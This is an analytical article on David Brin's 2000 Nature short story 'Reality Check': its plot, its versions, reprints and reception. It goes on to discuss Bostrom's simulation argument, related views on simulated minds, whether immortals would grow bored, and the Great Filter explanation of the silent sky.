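# David Brin's "Reality Check", a short story that tells its readers they live in a simulation

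## The story, its two versions and its reprints

"Reality Check" is a very short science fiction story by the American writer David Brin. The science journal *Nature* printed it on 16 March 2000. Brin wrote it as a wake-up message to a godlike being, the dreamer, who has chosen to forget what it is and live around the year 2000 as an ordinary person, the reader. The narrator, an unnamed fellow god, tries several ways to remind the dreamer who it is and then gives up.

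Brin, born in California in 1950, has a doctorate in physics and became known for the Uplift novels, in which older species engineer animals to be intelligent and then keep them as clients. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Brin, David* entry ranks him among the most important writers of hard science fiction (the kind that relies on real science) to appear in the 1980s. It also remarks on his "stubborn optimism", though the narrator of "Reality Check" shows little of it.

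"Reality Check" belongs to Futures, a series of one-page stories that Henry Gee edited for *Nature*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Nature* entry, the first run appeared weekly from November 1999 to December 2000, Arthur C. Clarke wrote the opening story, and established authors wrote most of the rest. Joan Slonczewski, a practising microbiologist, contributed "Tuberculosis Bacteria Join UN". In that story, according to a reader's review of *Year's Best SF 6* on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, nanocomputers meant to monitor and heal the human body end up in bacteria, which become intelligent and plead self-defence for the millions they have killed.

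Brin assumes some familiarity with four ideas from outside fiction. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that a computer produces the world we experience. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations although there seem to be many places where they could arise. The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from developing into civilisations that spread visibly through space. Brin and Hanson had already borrowed from each other on this subject. In his essay *The Great Filter*, Hanson calls the absence of aliens "The Great Silence", citing a paper that Brin published in 1983. The singularity is a point at which intelligence greater than human arises and change becomes hard for people today to foresee. The word does not occur in the story, but Brin later put it in a subtitle.

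### The plot

Brin's "Reality Check" opens with an instruction in computing jargon. The narrator asks the reader to pause, scan the text for embedded code and check that code against a "verifier" in the blind spot of the left eye. If the two do not match, the message is for somebody else, and the reader may carry on and treat the page as light entertainment. If they match, the reader should gradually begin to remember.

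Brin designed this test so that no result could distinguish an ordinary reader from the dreamer. The blind spot is the patch of retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and it has no light receptors, so nobody sees anything with it. A person who finds no code there may be an ordinary reader, or may be the dreamer failing to look properly, which the narrator complains about towards the end.

The dreamer had asked for a wake-up call in the form of a story, so the narrator tells one. A race of mighty beings, recognisably human, spends most of its history on survival and housekeeping. When life gets easier, they search the sky and find no sign of anyone else. Their sages consider the usual explanations, that habitable planets are rare, that life seldom starts, or that intelligence is a fluke. Another is that some filter removes every species that becomes too advanced, in which case a trial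 worse than any before may lie ahead. Optimists answer that the trial may already be over and that theirs may be the first species to survive it. Then a few of them notice how dramatic their situation is and take this as a clue. The narrator doesn't say what it implies, but presumably the inference is that an age so finely balanced between triumph and ruin looks more like something chosen for its plot than something that merely happened.

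The dreamer does not wake, and the narrator starts again, this time with patent law. Societies grant intellectual property to encourage invention and to make inventions public so that others can build on them. The narrator then supposes that the number of possible inventions is limited. Any musical tradition, for example, has only so many good eight-bar melodies, and the early composers take the best ones. Later generations call those composers geniuses, though they were mainly lucky to come first.

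Overpopulation was straining the mighty race's planet. Some of them wanted to go back to an imagined rural past, but most chose to rely entirely on invention to solve the problem. They passed generous patent laws, taught their children to disrespect tradition, and built networks that spread every new idea at once. They hoped to end with wealth, sanity and "universal knowledge". That phrase and "exponentiating creativity" together form the second clue, as they describe a finite stock that is drawn on ever faster. Brin does not go into the arithmetic, but when consumption keeps doubling, a stock a thousand times larger lasts only about ten doublings longer.

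The plan worked, and the narrator now explains where the dreamer comes from. The mortals of that age went through a frenzy of discovery and used up "the possible". Robin Chen, the last surviving person born in the twentieth century, died in 2174, aged at least 173, when a rejuvenation treatment failed. On her deathbed she boasted of the world her generation had made, with its perfect ecosystem and freedom from disease and poverty. She envied her heirs their immortality, instant access to all knowledge and power to send thoughts across the cosmos. The heirs call the same green and peaceful world the Wasteland, and they resent the dead for leaving them "nothing, nothing at all to do".

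So each god extends "a limited sub-portion" of itself into a simulated world and lives there as something less than a god, with its memory blocked. Most choose the Transition Era, the decades around the year 2000, because failure then seemed more likely than success and almost anything still seemed possible. The narrator adds that the era ended just before mathematicians realised that the world around us almost has to be a simulation. Brin gives no argument for this claim, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom published one in 2003.

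Brin casts the reader as one of the gods, dreaming inside a simulation. In many other simulation stories, the people inside are creatures who learn that a programmer made them. Brin's dreamer entered voluntarily, left most of itself outside, and could in principle leave through the "exit protocols". The narrator therefore speaks like a worried friend and uses the word "beloved". The status of the other people in the dreamer's world is less clear. Some may also be gods, since so much of the population has taken to dreaming, and the rest may be scenery. A reader whose codes don't match learns only that this message was meant for someone else.

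The story explains almost in passing why there is no sign of other civilizations. Every intelligent species struggles upwards, becomes godlike and then grows bored, so none of them ever visits the others. Becoming gods is the Great Filter. The narrator concedes that some other race may find a way past it, but says this one has not. When the dreamer still doesn't wake, the narrator gives up and tells it to go back to its dream, smile at the tale, and turn the page to new "discoveries".

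That last word, in its quotation marks, has more force because the story appeared in *Nature*. A subscriber who turned the page in March 2000 found scientists reporting things they believed nobody had known before. If the narrator is right, the gods knew all of it long ago and the scientists are playing at finding it out. The passage about melodies would have stung the same readers, since scientists also compete to be first and are credited with genius when they are. The narrator even starts by supplying the excuse a *Nature* reader would have reached for anyway, that this is only some fluff in a serious journal. The journal's contents list, which Hanson (2000) copied out the next day in *Brin story in Nature*, placed the story on page 229 of volume 404 with a teaser in the same spirit: "Do you sometimes get the feeling that everything's too bad to be true?"

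### The *Nature* text and the longer text

The story has two main versions. The one in *Nature* is roughly 900 words long, and the one on Brin's website is about 1,200. The events and their order are the same in both. Most of the extra words in the website version are ornamental, but a few affect the argument.

In the shorter version of Brin's *Reality Check*, which appeared in *Nature*, the narrator says that "only so many eight-bar melodies" can exist in a musical tradition. The website version limits this to "pleasing and distinct" melodies. Without that limit, the claim is true but too weak to support the argument. Eight bars of four beats, with one note to a beat and eight notes of a scale to choose from, allow 8 to the power 32 melodies, or about 8 × 10²⁸, more than any population of composers could use up. Only the pleasing ones could plausibly run short. Brin's meaning is the same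 in both versions, because the next sentence in *Nature* says that composers use up "the best melodies", but the website version includes the qualification in the claim itself.

In the longer text, the narrator extends the claim beyond music to every form of creativity, using Frankenstein as an example. The first author to tell such a story won praise for originality, and later ones were repeating a cliché. This example is sharper than the melodies because it concerns Brin's own trade. *Nature*'s readers got only the melodies and had to extend the claim to science and everything else themselves.

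Two other additions concern the age that the dreamer has chosen. The website text names the frenzy of discovery the Cascade. It also lists what seemed possible in the Transition Era, which the *Nature* text merely calls a time of drama. The list is made up of pairs that run from UFOs to galactic empires, from artificial intelligence to biological war and from madness to hope, and it helps the reader see why a bored immortal might pick this period over another. The longer text also includes a remark that travel between the stars was difficult but not impossible, without which a silent sky would hardly be a puzzle.

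The joke about the magazine changes with the venue. The magazine is "an otherwise serious science magazine" in *Nature* and a stylish modern one on the website. Brin (2016), in *A free Brin story for you*, posted the story on his blog as a "campfire story", and in that version the fluff appears in a slightly whimsical science fiction story. Apart from this change and the date of the Transition Era, the 2016 text closely follows the longer version. The website puts the era around the end of the last millennium, while the blog puts it around the beginning of "the last mortal millennium", so it still falls in the time of a reader in 2016.

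It is unclear which text came first. According to the website, the story first appeared in *Nature* in 2000, but a copyright notice a few lines further down is dated 1997. Brin does not explain the gap. The Futures series did not exist in 1997, so if the date is right he wrote the story for some other purpose and adapted it later.

The wording offers some support for that. The *Nature* text has "most choose the Transition Era as a locus for our dreams", where "our" has nothing to refer to. The longer text has the grammatical "most of us choose", so it looks as if "of us" was cut to fit a page. The longer text also seems to have been edited, because it has "an stylish modern magazine", where the "an" is probably left over from "an otherwise serious". Most likely, Brin drafted the long version first, cut it by about a quarter for *Nature*, and later lightly revised the long one for general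 use. This is a guess from a few small words, and a mistyped year on a web page would also explain the date.

### Reprints and reception

David G. Hartwell reprinted the one-page story in *Year's Best SF 6*, published in June 2001. In a review also titled *Year's Best SF 6*, Silver counted seven *Nature* pieces among the anthology's 27 stories and hoped that somebody would collect the journal's other pieces. Hartwell seems to have used the journal's text, since reviewers of his book quote the melodies and the closing lines in their shorter wording. He and Kathryn Cramer reprinted the story again in *The Hard SF Renaissance* in 2002. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *David Brin* page lists both anthologies and the story's only result in an awards poll, 22nd place among short stories in the 2001 Locus Awards, which readers of the magazine *Locus* decide by vote. Brin's longer story of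 the same year, "Stones of Significance", won the novelette category in the readers' poll of the magazine *Analog*.

Worlds Without End's *Reality Check* page lists two more reprints, both from 2003. One was in *Live Without a Net*, an anthology edited by Lou Anders. Tangent Online's review, *Live Without a Net, edited by Lou Anders*, says Anders challenged his authors to imagine futures with no cybertechnology at all. The story was an odd fit, because Brin's gods spend their days inside simulations. The other reprint was in *Tomorrow Happens*, a collection of Brin's own stories and essays that also includes the essay "Do We Really Want Immortality?". NESFA published the collection and printed 1,500 copies, 200 of them boxed.

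Brin then issued the story separately as an ebook. Apple Books lists a release date of 25 June 2011 and a length of seven pages. Author Wars lists the same year, a price of 99 cents and the subtitle "A Short Story Set After the Singularity", but notes that Amazon dated the release to June 2012. Brin has since made the ebook free. He also included the story in two later collections, *Insistence of Vision* (2016) and *The Best of David Brin* (Subterranean Press, 2021).

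Reviewers have mostly met "Reality Check" in a thick anthology, and they disagree about its tone. Hartwell's introduction calls it a humorous tale, according to the LibraryThing reviewer, who saw little humour in it and found it somewhat obscure, granting only that the closing lines were wry in a scientific journal. The same reviewer wondered whether Brin meant it as a rejoinder to *The Matrix*, the 1999 film about people who unknowingly live in a simulation. If the copyright date of 1997 is correct, Brin wrote the story before the film came out. The reviewer also pointed to older fiction about a decadent humanity withdrawing into artificial worlds, including Clarke's *The City and the Stars*.

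In Strange Horizons' *The Hard Science Fiction Renaissance* (2003), a review of the second Hartwell anthology, Greg Beatty described the story as a thought experiment with the reader as its main character, "standing in for all of humanity". He is right about the thought experiment and the reader's role, but the reader does not stand in for all of humanity, because the narrator is calling to a single god who has lost itself among humans. The advertising copy for *Insistence of Vision* on NetGalley, a site that supplies advance copies to reviewers, comes closer. It describes the story as a request for "just one of you" to wake up.

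The most substantial response is Killheffer (2002), a *Books* column in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*. Killheffer thought few of Hartwell's *Nature* pieces worked well as stories. He called them thought-pieces that offered a quick kick but lacked the other pleasures of literature. But he opened his column with Brin's story and took its idea seriously enough to argue with it. He compared it with Robert Silverberg's "The Millennium Express", whose characters blow up the world's monuments because they feel their forebears have left them nothing to attempt. He asked whether the two stories might describe science fiction itself, whose founders had already taken space travel, alien contact and time travel as subjects.

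He answered no, arguing that exploring a space of ideas adds to it. A new notion such as alternate history or terraforming can lead to dozens of kinds of story that nobody could have written before. This is a real objection to the melody example, which assumes that composers work through a fixed list. But it rests on the history of one young genre. Decades of growth in science fiction are compatible with Brin's premise, in which ideas run out only after a whole civilisation has pushed invention as hard as it can.

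The first reactions came within two days of publication, on an internet mailing list. Robin Hanson posted his notice there on 17 March 2000, saying that Brin mentions the Great Filter and "names a character after me (sort of)". The character must be Robin Chen, a woman who shares his first name.

Sandberg (2000) replied the next day, suggesting that a god's omniscience could be a problem of the kind Brin describes. A short program can generate every possible computer program, one after another, even though any single program on that list may be arbitrarily complicated. The whole list can therefore be simpler than its parts. If the universe resembles the list, containing in some sense everything that could happen, then knowing all of it might amount to knowing something rather simple. The parts would still be complicated, however, so a god who turned from the whole to one of them would have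 much to study.

Readers of the 2016 blog post commented briefly on the story before turning to other subjects. One asked what people do after they wake up, a fair question because the narrator never gives the dreamer a reason to come back. Scholars appear to have written almost nothing about the story, and its written record consists of anthology reviews, catalogue entries and reader discussions like this one.

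## Is the reader probably simulated?

The mathematicians in Brin's story conclude that the world "almost has to be" a simulation, but the narrator leaves out their reasoning. Three years after the story was published, Bostrom (2003) came close to the same conclusion in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* He argued that one of three propositions must be true, the third being that we almost certainly live in a simulation.

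### The simulation argument

Bostrom begins by assuming substrate-independence, the idea that a mind does not need brain tissue. On this assumption, a computer that reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses, would have conscious experiences too. He refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

He then estimates how much computation an ancestor-simulation, which covers the whole mental history of humankind, would take. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and about 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, so he puts the total at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (His figures multiply out to more than ten times that, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might manage 10⁴² operations a second, so it would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Simulating the surroundings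 adds little computation, because the computer only has to fill in the details that somebody is looking at.

The rest is a matter of counting. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I the average number that each interested civilisation runs. Bostrom assumes that each simulation holds as many people as a real history does, so the number of people cancels out. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

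f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in ten survives, one in ten survivors is interested in running simulations, and each of those runs 1,000. That makes ten simulated histories for every real one, so f_sim is 10/11, or about 0.91. With a million simulations each, it rises to 0.9999. But if only one survivor in ten thousand is interested and each runs 1,000, f_sim drops to about 0.01.

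Bostrom expects that posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor-simulations would run an enormous number of them, because the simulations would take so little of their computing power. If he is right, almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation, unless almost no civilisations become posthuman or almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor-simulations.

If a fraction x of people like you live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, you should put your chance of living in one at x. Bostrom calls this a "bland indifference principle" and illustrates it with a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you have never been tested, you should put your chance of carrying it at 60%.

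This still falls short of "almost has to be". In 2003, Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three propositions. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gave the third a "substantial probability" and declined to name a number. To reach the narrator's conclusion, the mathematicians would also have to rule out the first two.

In the history Brin's narrator tells, every intelligent species that struggles upwards ends as gods, which makes f_P, the fraction of civilizations that reach a posthuman stage, high. The gods are bored and escape into simulated lives, which keeps f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilizations interested in simulating their ancestors, high too. Bruiger (2023) asked in *A Refutation of the Simulation Argument* why people with unlimited computers would copy their ancestors when they could invent new characters and situations. Brin's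 gods revisit the past because their ancestors used up all the new situations.

Bostrom gives several reasons why posthumans might never feel such a motive. They might come to think it wrong to create people who will suffer, although he notes that we usually consider humanity's existence good and that a ban would need reliable enforcement. They might be so much cleverer than we are that they would learn nothing from the simulations. Or they might find recreation a clumsy way to get pleasure when they could stimulate their brains' reward centres directly. This last reason is the most relevant to Brin's story, but his gods would probably not be satisfied with such stimulation, because it would not provide the danger and even despair they want.

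Bostrom adds that the second proposition holds only if posthuman societies contain hardly any wealthy, independent individuals who have human desires and are free to act on them. Brin's gods are such individuals. On a mailing list, Bostrom (2001) wrote that the best outcome was for the second proposition to be true, with practically all posthuman civilisations losing "a typical human motivation". If the first is true, we never become posthuman, and if the third is true, the simulators may well switch us off when we need a lot of computing power to run.

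The mathematicians who made the discovery presumably lived in the original history, which the narrator calls Reality Level Prime. If so, their reasoning may have been good, but their conclusion was false about themselves. Bostrom's argument allows for this, because if everyone bets on being simulated, nearly everyone wins and only the few original people lose. The narrator never wonders whether Reality Level Prime is itself a simulation, though Bostrom points out that simulators would have the same reason for doubt as anyone else.

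### Dreamers and created minds

Bostrom and Brin count different people. Bostrom's simulated people are new minds that begin when the program starts and have no life outside it, while Brin's dreamers already exist outside the simulation and have forgotten that they do. Bruiger draws a similar line between the players of a computer game, who have bodies elsewhere, and characters who exist only in the program. He says that a player of virtual reality knows the difference between the game and the world, but Brin's dreamers don't, because their memories are blocked.

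The philosopher Barry Dainton's count suits Brin's case better. In *Innocence Lost* (2002), he imagined future people using brain implants or drugs to have controlled hallucinations of the past, with false memories temporarily hiding their own. He expected them to do this occasionally for history lessons and far more often for entertainment. He counted days of experience because few people would want to spend whole lifetimes there. Six billion people lived about 2 × 10¹² days in 2002. If humanity lasts another 10,000 generations of ten billion people each, and everyone makes a single one-day visit to 2002, that adds 10¹⁴ simulated days, or about 50 for every real one.

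Dainton's version has a great advantage over Bostrom's, because it doesn't require a computer to be conscious; the visitors' own brains have the experiences. Dainton doubted that a program could have experiences, but thought that controlled hallucinations should worry people with almost any philosophical view. He counted days only because he assumed lifespans like ours, and noted that whole lives could be counted instead if people lived much longer, as Brin's immortals do.

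The story gives no numbers, so a similar count for Brin's gods has to use invented ones. If there are ten billion gods and each has dreamed 30 lives set around the year 2000, there are 300 billion dreamed lives, compared with about six billion real people alive at the time. If everybody else in the dreams has no mind, a conscious person who seems to be living in 2000 has a 98% chance of being a god.

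Now suppose that the dreamers share their worlds, and that each world has six billion inhabitants, one in a thousand of them a dreamer. Then there are 50,000 simulated worlds. If the other inhabitants are conscious too, only about one person in 50,000 is an original human and about one in a thousand is a god. Nearly everyone is a person the program created, which is the kind of simulated person Bostrom had in mind.

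For a reader who is not a dreamer, the answer depends on whether the extras have minds. If they don't, any conscious person who isn't a god must be one of the original humans, and is certainly not simulated. If they do, the odds that such a person is simulated are almost 50,000 to one. So an ordinary reader can't conclude anything from the dreamers' existence alone. They also need to know whether a program can be conscious. Dainton's visitors had seemed to make it unnecessary to assume that one can.

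### The party guest and the evidence of drama

Robin Hanson wrote *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) for readers who might be minor characters in a simulation. He expected future people to run some simulations for research but perhaps the vast majority for entertainment. In his main example, a future guest visits a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation might last one night and contain only the party and a few people visible from the building. If the guest wandered off into the city, the program might erase the partygoers and create people in the street instead.

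A simulated partygoer who knew this would have reason to keep the guest entertained and no reason to save for retirement. Nobody knows anything so specific, but Hanson thought that many possible simulations would favor similar behavior. He advised readers to live more for today, care somewhat less about others, try to be dramatic, keep famous people interested, and take part in pivotal events, since simulators would be more likely to keep such people running. In his FAQ, Bostrom grants that these considerations may be sound, but he calls them "quite weak" and thinks that others may outweigh them.

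Brin uses drama differently, as a clue that might help the mighty race learn what it is. Whether it is a good clue depends on how common eventful lives are among simulated people and among real ones. Bostrom puts the number of humans so far at 100 billion, about 6% of whom were alive in 2000. If, purely for illustration, 90% of simulated lives are set around that date, then living at that time multiplies the odds that you are simulated by 15. Someone who started with a 1% probability of being simulated should raise it to about 13%.

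The clue provides no evidence if simulators run the whole of history, as in Bostrom's ancestor-simulations, because 6% of simulated people would then live around 2000, the same share as among real people. It also can't be added to Dainton's count or the invented one above. Both already compare simulated lives around 2000 with real lives around 2000, and everyone in that comparison sees the same drama. The number of simulations already reflects the period's popularity, so a reader who adds the drama as further evidence counts it twice.

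Any civilisation that becomes godlike must go through that transition once outside a simulation, and the people living through it will find it just as suspenseful. In Brin's story, the mighty race who noticed the drama were the original mortals, so if they took it as a sign that they were simulated, they were wrong.

In his FAQ, Bostrom considers a more personal form of the clue under the heading "What if one is Elon Musk?" If simulators run partial simulations that focus on famous people and fill in the rest with little computation, an extraordinary life might be some extra evidence of simulation. He calls the reasoning murky. It would give an ordinary subscriber to *Nature* little evidence of being simulated, and the dreamers in Brin's story hide in ordinary lives.

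The FAQ also describes an observation that would settle the matter, a window popping up in front of you to announce that you are in a simulation. The narrator's message attempts something like this, but it appears as fiction in a magazine, and a human author could have written the same page without help from any gods.

### Objections

The assumption about consciousness is the weakest part of Bostrom's argument. Dainton objected that people who reject it can also reject all three propositions. They can expect humanity to survive and run huge numbers of ancestor-simulations, and still deny that they are in one, because they think no conscious being is. Bruiger objected that Bostrom assumes consciousness can exist without a body, and argued that a free-standing computer is not an agent acting for its own purposes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies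 that critics must say which physical structure a simulation lacks, since a better simulation might include it. This is a fair demand, but it only shifts the burden of proof. We don't yet know which features of a brain produce experience, so nobody can show that a program has them all.

The philosopher David Chalmers is sympathetic to the argument but thinks Bostrom's list of three is too short. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he calls anything that would prevent simulated people from outnumbering the rest a "sim blocker", and he adds several. Conscious simulations might be impossible or take too much computing power, or simulators might avoid creating conscious minds. Posthumans might also fill the universe with unsimulated beings whose experiences resemble ours, such as robots or biological re-creations of history on other planets. Finally, ours might be the only civilisation,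 in which case Bostrom's second proposition would depend on one civilisation's choice instead of requiring nearly all advanced civilisations to make the same one.

Chalmers also points out that Bostrom's premises show we should be confident that either something blocks the simulations or we are in one, but do not strictly prove that one of the three propositions is true. The narrator's "almost has to be" therefore requires good evidence against every blocker on the longer list, and the story addresses only some of them.

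Some critics say the simulation argument undermines itself. It relies on what we have learned about computers and physics, but if we live in a simulation, those findings describe the simulation and may be wrong about the world that runs it. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, the world outside must permit simulations, because it contains one. If we aren't, our evidence is sound and the argument still holds. This defends the claim that one of the three propositions is true, but it doesn't favour the third. Chalmers goes further and says that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably in a simulation, since that is the most likely explanation. That inference seems hasty, because scientists could also be wrong about the limits of computers in a world that isn't simulated.

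Some philosophers also object to the indifference principle. They hold that a person who sees a real table has the table itself as evidence, which a simulated person lacks, so the two are not in the same position. Chalmers replies that if you know nine in ten apparent zebras in a zoo are holograms, you should be 90% confident that the one in front of you is a hologram, even if it is real. This reply is convincing, provided that you know the proportion. Bruiger objects that nobody has any basis for putting values into Bostrom's formula. He is right, but Bostrom uses the formula only to show that the three propositions can't all be false.

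Physicists have tried to rule out the possibility that we live in a simulation. Vazza argued in a 2025 paper that it is nearly impossible on astrophysical grounds. Bostrom responds in his FAQ that such arguments assume a complete simulation of the universe, whereas a convincing one could leave out most of it.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) makes the bolder claim that a full account of physics must include truths no algorithm can reach, so no computer could reproduce our universe and the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible". *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this confuses what we can prove about a universe with what the universe has to compute. A program can run step by step even when no general method can predict whether it will ever stop. Ruling out simulation would require a physical process that does something no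 ordinary computer can do, and nobody has found one. The reply is right, but Brin's premise would hold even if it were wrong, because his dreamers only need a setting that convinces them. Ordinary dreams do that without reproducing any physics.

### The order of the ideas

Simulated people were already being discussed when *Nature* printed the story. Dainton quotes the physicist Frank Tipler, who asked in 1994 how we know we aren't a simulation inside a gigantic computer, and answered that we can't know.

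In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) described people who outlive their bodies as programs in simulated worlds. They might discover the laws of their world by patient experiment, but not the nature or even the existence of the computer running it. He then argued that any process can count as a simulation of any world under a complicated enough interpretation, so even the jostling atoms in a rock could be read as a mind. In his view, all possible worlds are equally real to whoever lives in them, and running a simulation only lets us observe one of them.

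Unlike Bostrom's argument, Moravec's essay doesn't use a ratio of simulated people to real ones. Its view that every mind exists whether or not anyone runs it would make such a ratio hard to define. The 2026 paper on simulated consciousness avoids this conclusion by excluding arbitrary interpretations. When Moravec discusses probability, he says we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest universe that could produce our minds.

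Brin's story followed in March 2000, or earlier if its copyright date of 1997 is right. It contains the conclusion that we almost certainly live in a simulation, a motive for the simulators and a preferred period, but no calculation. Bostrom's paper dates its first version to May 2001, but a draft was circulating before then. When Hanson announced his essay on a mailing list on 13 March 2001, Bostrom replied the same day with the three propositions from "my paper". He recalls trying a rough version on colleagues at conferences for a couple of years before he wrote it up, which would date the idea to about 1999. He and Brin could easily have arrived at the idea separately.

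Hanson is the only person known to have read the story before writing on the subject. But in his essay, written a year after he announced the story to a mailing list, he credits Bostrom's paper as the immediate inspiration and films such as *The Matrix* as a more distant one. His announcement also mentions only films by name. Bostrom cites two of Moravec's books for their estimates of computing power and the pace of technology, and thanks Hanson among others, but he does not mention Brin in his notes or acknowledgements.

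Hanson might have had Brin's Transition Era in mind when he set his party at the turn of the millennium, but he doesn't say so, and a millennium party was an obvious example for anyone writing about a memorable party in early 2001.

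## Would godlike beings grow bored, and would that explain the silent sky?

Brin's gods escape into simulated lives because they are bored, and the narrator blames the same boredom for the empty sky. The first claim treats discovery as mining, where whoever comes first gets the best finds. A civilisation that rewards novelty, spreads every find immediately and forgets nothing runs out of discoveries fastest, and its descendants inherit the results without the experience of finding them. The gods could be bored even with discoveries left to make, if those were too minor, or too much like what they already have, to be worth the search.

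This fits fundamental physics well. Richard Feynman compared finding the laws of nature to discovering America, which can happen only once. Brin's example, music, is a harder case.

### How many melodies there are

An eight-bar melody with two notes to a beat instead of one has 64 notes, which raises the number of possible melodies from 8³² to 8⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. If ten billion composers had each written a new one every second since the Big Bang, they would have written fewer than one in 10³⁰ of them.

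The condition in the longer text, "pleasing and distinct", therefore has to shrink the number enormously. Distinctness alone doesn't shrink it much. If listeners hear two melodies as the same whenever they differ in three notes or fewer, each melody has about 14 million near-copies, which still leaves at least 4 × 10⁵⁰ melodies that listeners could tell apart.

Requiring melodies to be pleasant can reduce their number far more, because taste limits the choice at every note. If two of the eight notes would sound right at each point, there are 2⁶⁴ pleasing melodies, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Ten billion composers each writing one a day would need five million years to finish them. If an average of one and a half notes would sound right, they would finish in under three weeks. Nobody knows the true average, so the example shows only that melodies could run out. It also assumes melodies are eight bars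 long, and gods with machine-enhanced minds might enjoy much longer patterns.

Spider Robinson had already used the same idea in *Melancholy Elephants*. According to Author Wars' page on the story, it appeared in the June 1982 issue of *Analog* and won the Hugo Award for best short story. A composer's widow, Dorothy Martin, asks a senator to kill a bill that would make copyright perpetual. She argues that 88 notes allow a finite number of melodies, that many are unpleasant, and that many others are too alike to count separately. In her time, the Copyright Office rejects two in five musical submissions on the first computer search. The most popular living composer has produced 12 hours of music in fifty years, while the Beatles produced more than that in under ten. She says earlier composers had more enjoyable tunes left to find. Her husband killed himself after learning that the song he wrote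 for their anniversary had been popular in his early childhood.

Robinson's story already had finite melodies, lucky early composers and intellectual property law 18 years before *Nature* printed "Reality Check". Brin may well have read it, since he also wrote for *Analog* in the 1980s, but his note on "Reality Check" doesn't mention it. The two writers draw different conclusions. Robinson's widow fears permanent memory, so she wants the office to delete its records after fifty years and let later artists find the same tunes again without knowing it. Brin's gods use the same remedy on themselves, blocking their own memories and returning to an age when they still have everything to discover.

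Prometheus Unbound's *SHORT STORY REVIEW* (2010) credits John Stuart Mill with an earlier version of this worry. In his autobiography, Mill recalls that as a depressed young man he feared musical combinations would run out, because only a small proportion of them are beautiful. He also wondered whether life's pleasures would still be pleasures if reformers succeeded and nobody had to struggle any more, a fear even closer to Brin's Wasteland. Wordsworth's poems relieved him, because the enjoyment he found in them didn't depend on struggle. The narrator might answer that the gods have had much more time to tire of such poems.

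### Whether immortals would be bored

On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to improve humans through technology, Sandberg had found the narrator's worry plausible and compared the universe to a list of all possible programs. He thought the comparison especially apt if everything possible happens somewhere. Some physicists believe that every outcome of a quantum measurement occurs in its own branch of reality, and others think that new regions of space keep forming forever.

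A god who can list every program may still not know what each one does. For many programs, the only way to find out is to run them, and the list never ends. In that sense, no finite being can run out of possibilities, though it may still run out of ones it cares about.

Mike Lorrey answered Sandberg the same day. He doubted that immortals would be as obsessed with death as Brin makes them, and compared this to expecting a rich man to worry as much as a homeless one about where to spend the night. He saw Brin as a mortal trying to think like an immortal. The narrator's tone partly supports this objection, since calling people "blessed" when they are doomed to die sounds like a mortal's way of consoling himself. But the narrator complains mainly of having nothing to do, which is a problem rich people sometimes have.

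The Australian writer Damien Broderick had attacked this kind of consolation in 1998, in a published exchange about the singularity. He compared people who ask what we would do with endless life to a slave who asks what he would do with freedom. He conceded that some people would waste endless life and some would kill themselves in terror of it, but he thought most would gradually come to expect more of themselves. They could learn the violin, a new language or the mathematics they missed at school. He expected science to become one of their great diversions, even for those who only followed it as informed spectators.

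Broderick also thought there might be no limit to what we can discover, which the narrator denies. His other examples still hold if the narrator is right, because a person can enjoy learning what somebody else already knows. Brin's gods have lost this pleasure too, since they have instant access to all knowledge. A god who wanted to work out a proof would first have to hide the answer from itself, much as people already avoid hearing the score of a match they plan to watch later. Hiding one answer would be a small version of the dream, and it looks much safer than forgetting everything.

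Brin's story doesn't refer to the philosophical debate about immortality, but a 1973 essay by Bernard Williams offers a useful comparison. It discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who is 342 years old, thanks to an elixir of life, and has become bored, indifferent and cold. Williams thought this would happen to anyone who lived long enough. If her character stays the same, eventually everything that could matter to a person like her has already happened. If it changes enough to give her new interests, it is unclear whether her original wish to go on living has been satisfied. On this account, Elina's fixed character is enough to make her bored, so she could be bored even in a world full of new things, whereas the boredom Brin's narrator describes requires a world with nothing left to discover.

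John Martin Fischer replied that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Climbing a mountain to prove that you can may be worth doing only once, but good food, music, sex and friendship stay enjoyable when repeated, given some variety and enough time between them. This reply also weakens the melody example, because people happily listen to songs they have known for years. A shortage of new melodies would therefore hurt composers far more than audiences. Brin's mighty race taught its children a "hunger for the new", and the gods' misery may come as much from that upbringing as from the state of the world.

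Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularized the idea of the singularity, accepted the change that troubled Williams. He wrote that he could imagine living ten thousand years but that to live a million he would have to become "something greater", whereas the gods in Brin's story make themselves lesser beings.

### From boredom to silence

Even if the gods are bored, their boredom explains the silence only if it stops every civilisation from spreading. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson sets out a path of nine steps from dead matter to visible expansion:

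1. a suitable star system
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. our present stage
9. colonisation of space

Hanson counts about a billion trillion stars in the part of the universe whose past we can see, and apparently nothing has reached the last step from any of them. So at least one step must be much harder than it looks. His best guess is that most of the difficulty is biological. He estimates that life on Earth passed roughly nine hard biological steps, and he adds two further hurdles, finding the right sort of planet and not destroying ourselves. If the chance of passing each of these eleven is about one in a hundred, only one candidate in 10²² passes them all, which is enough to explain an empty sky.

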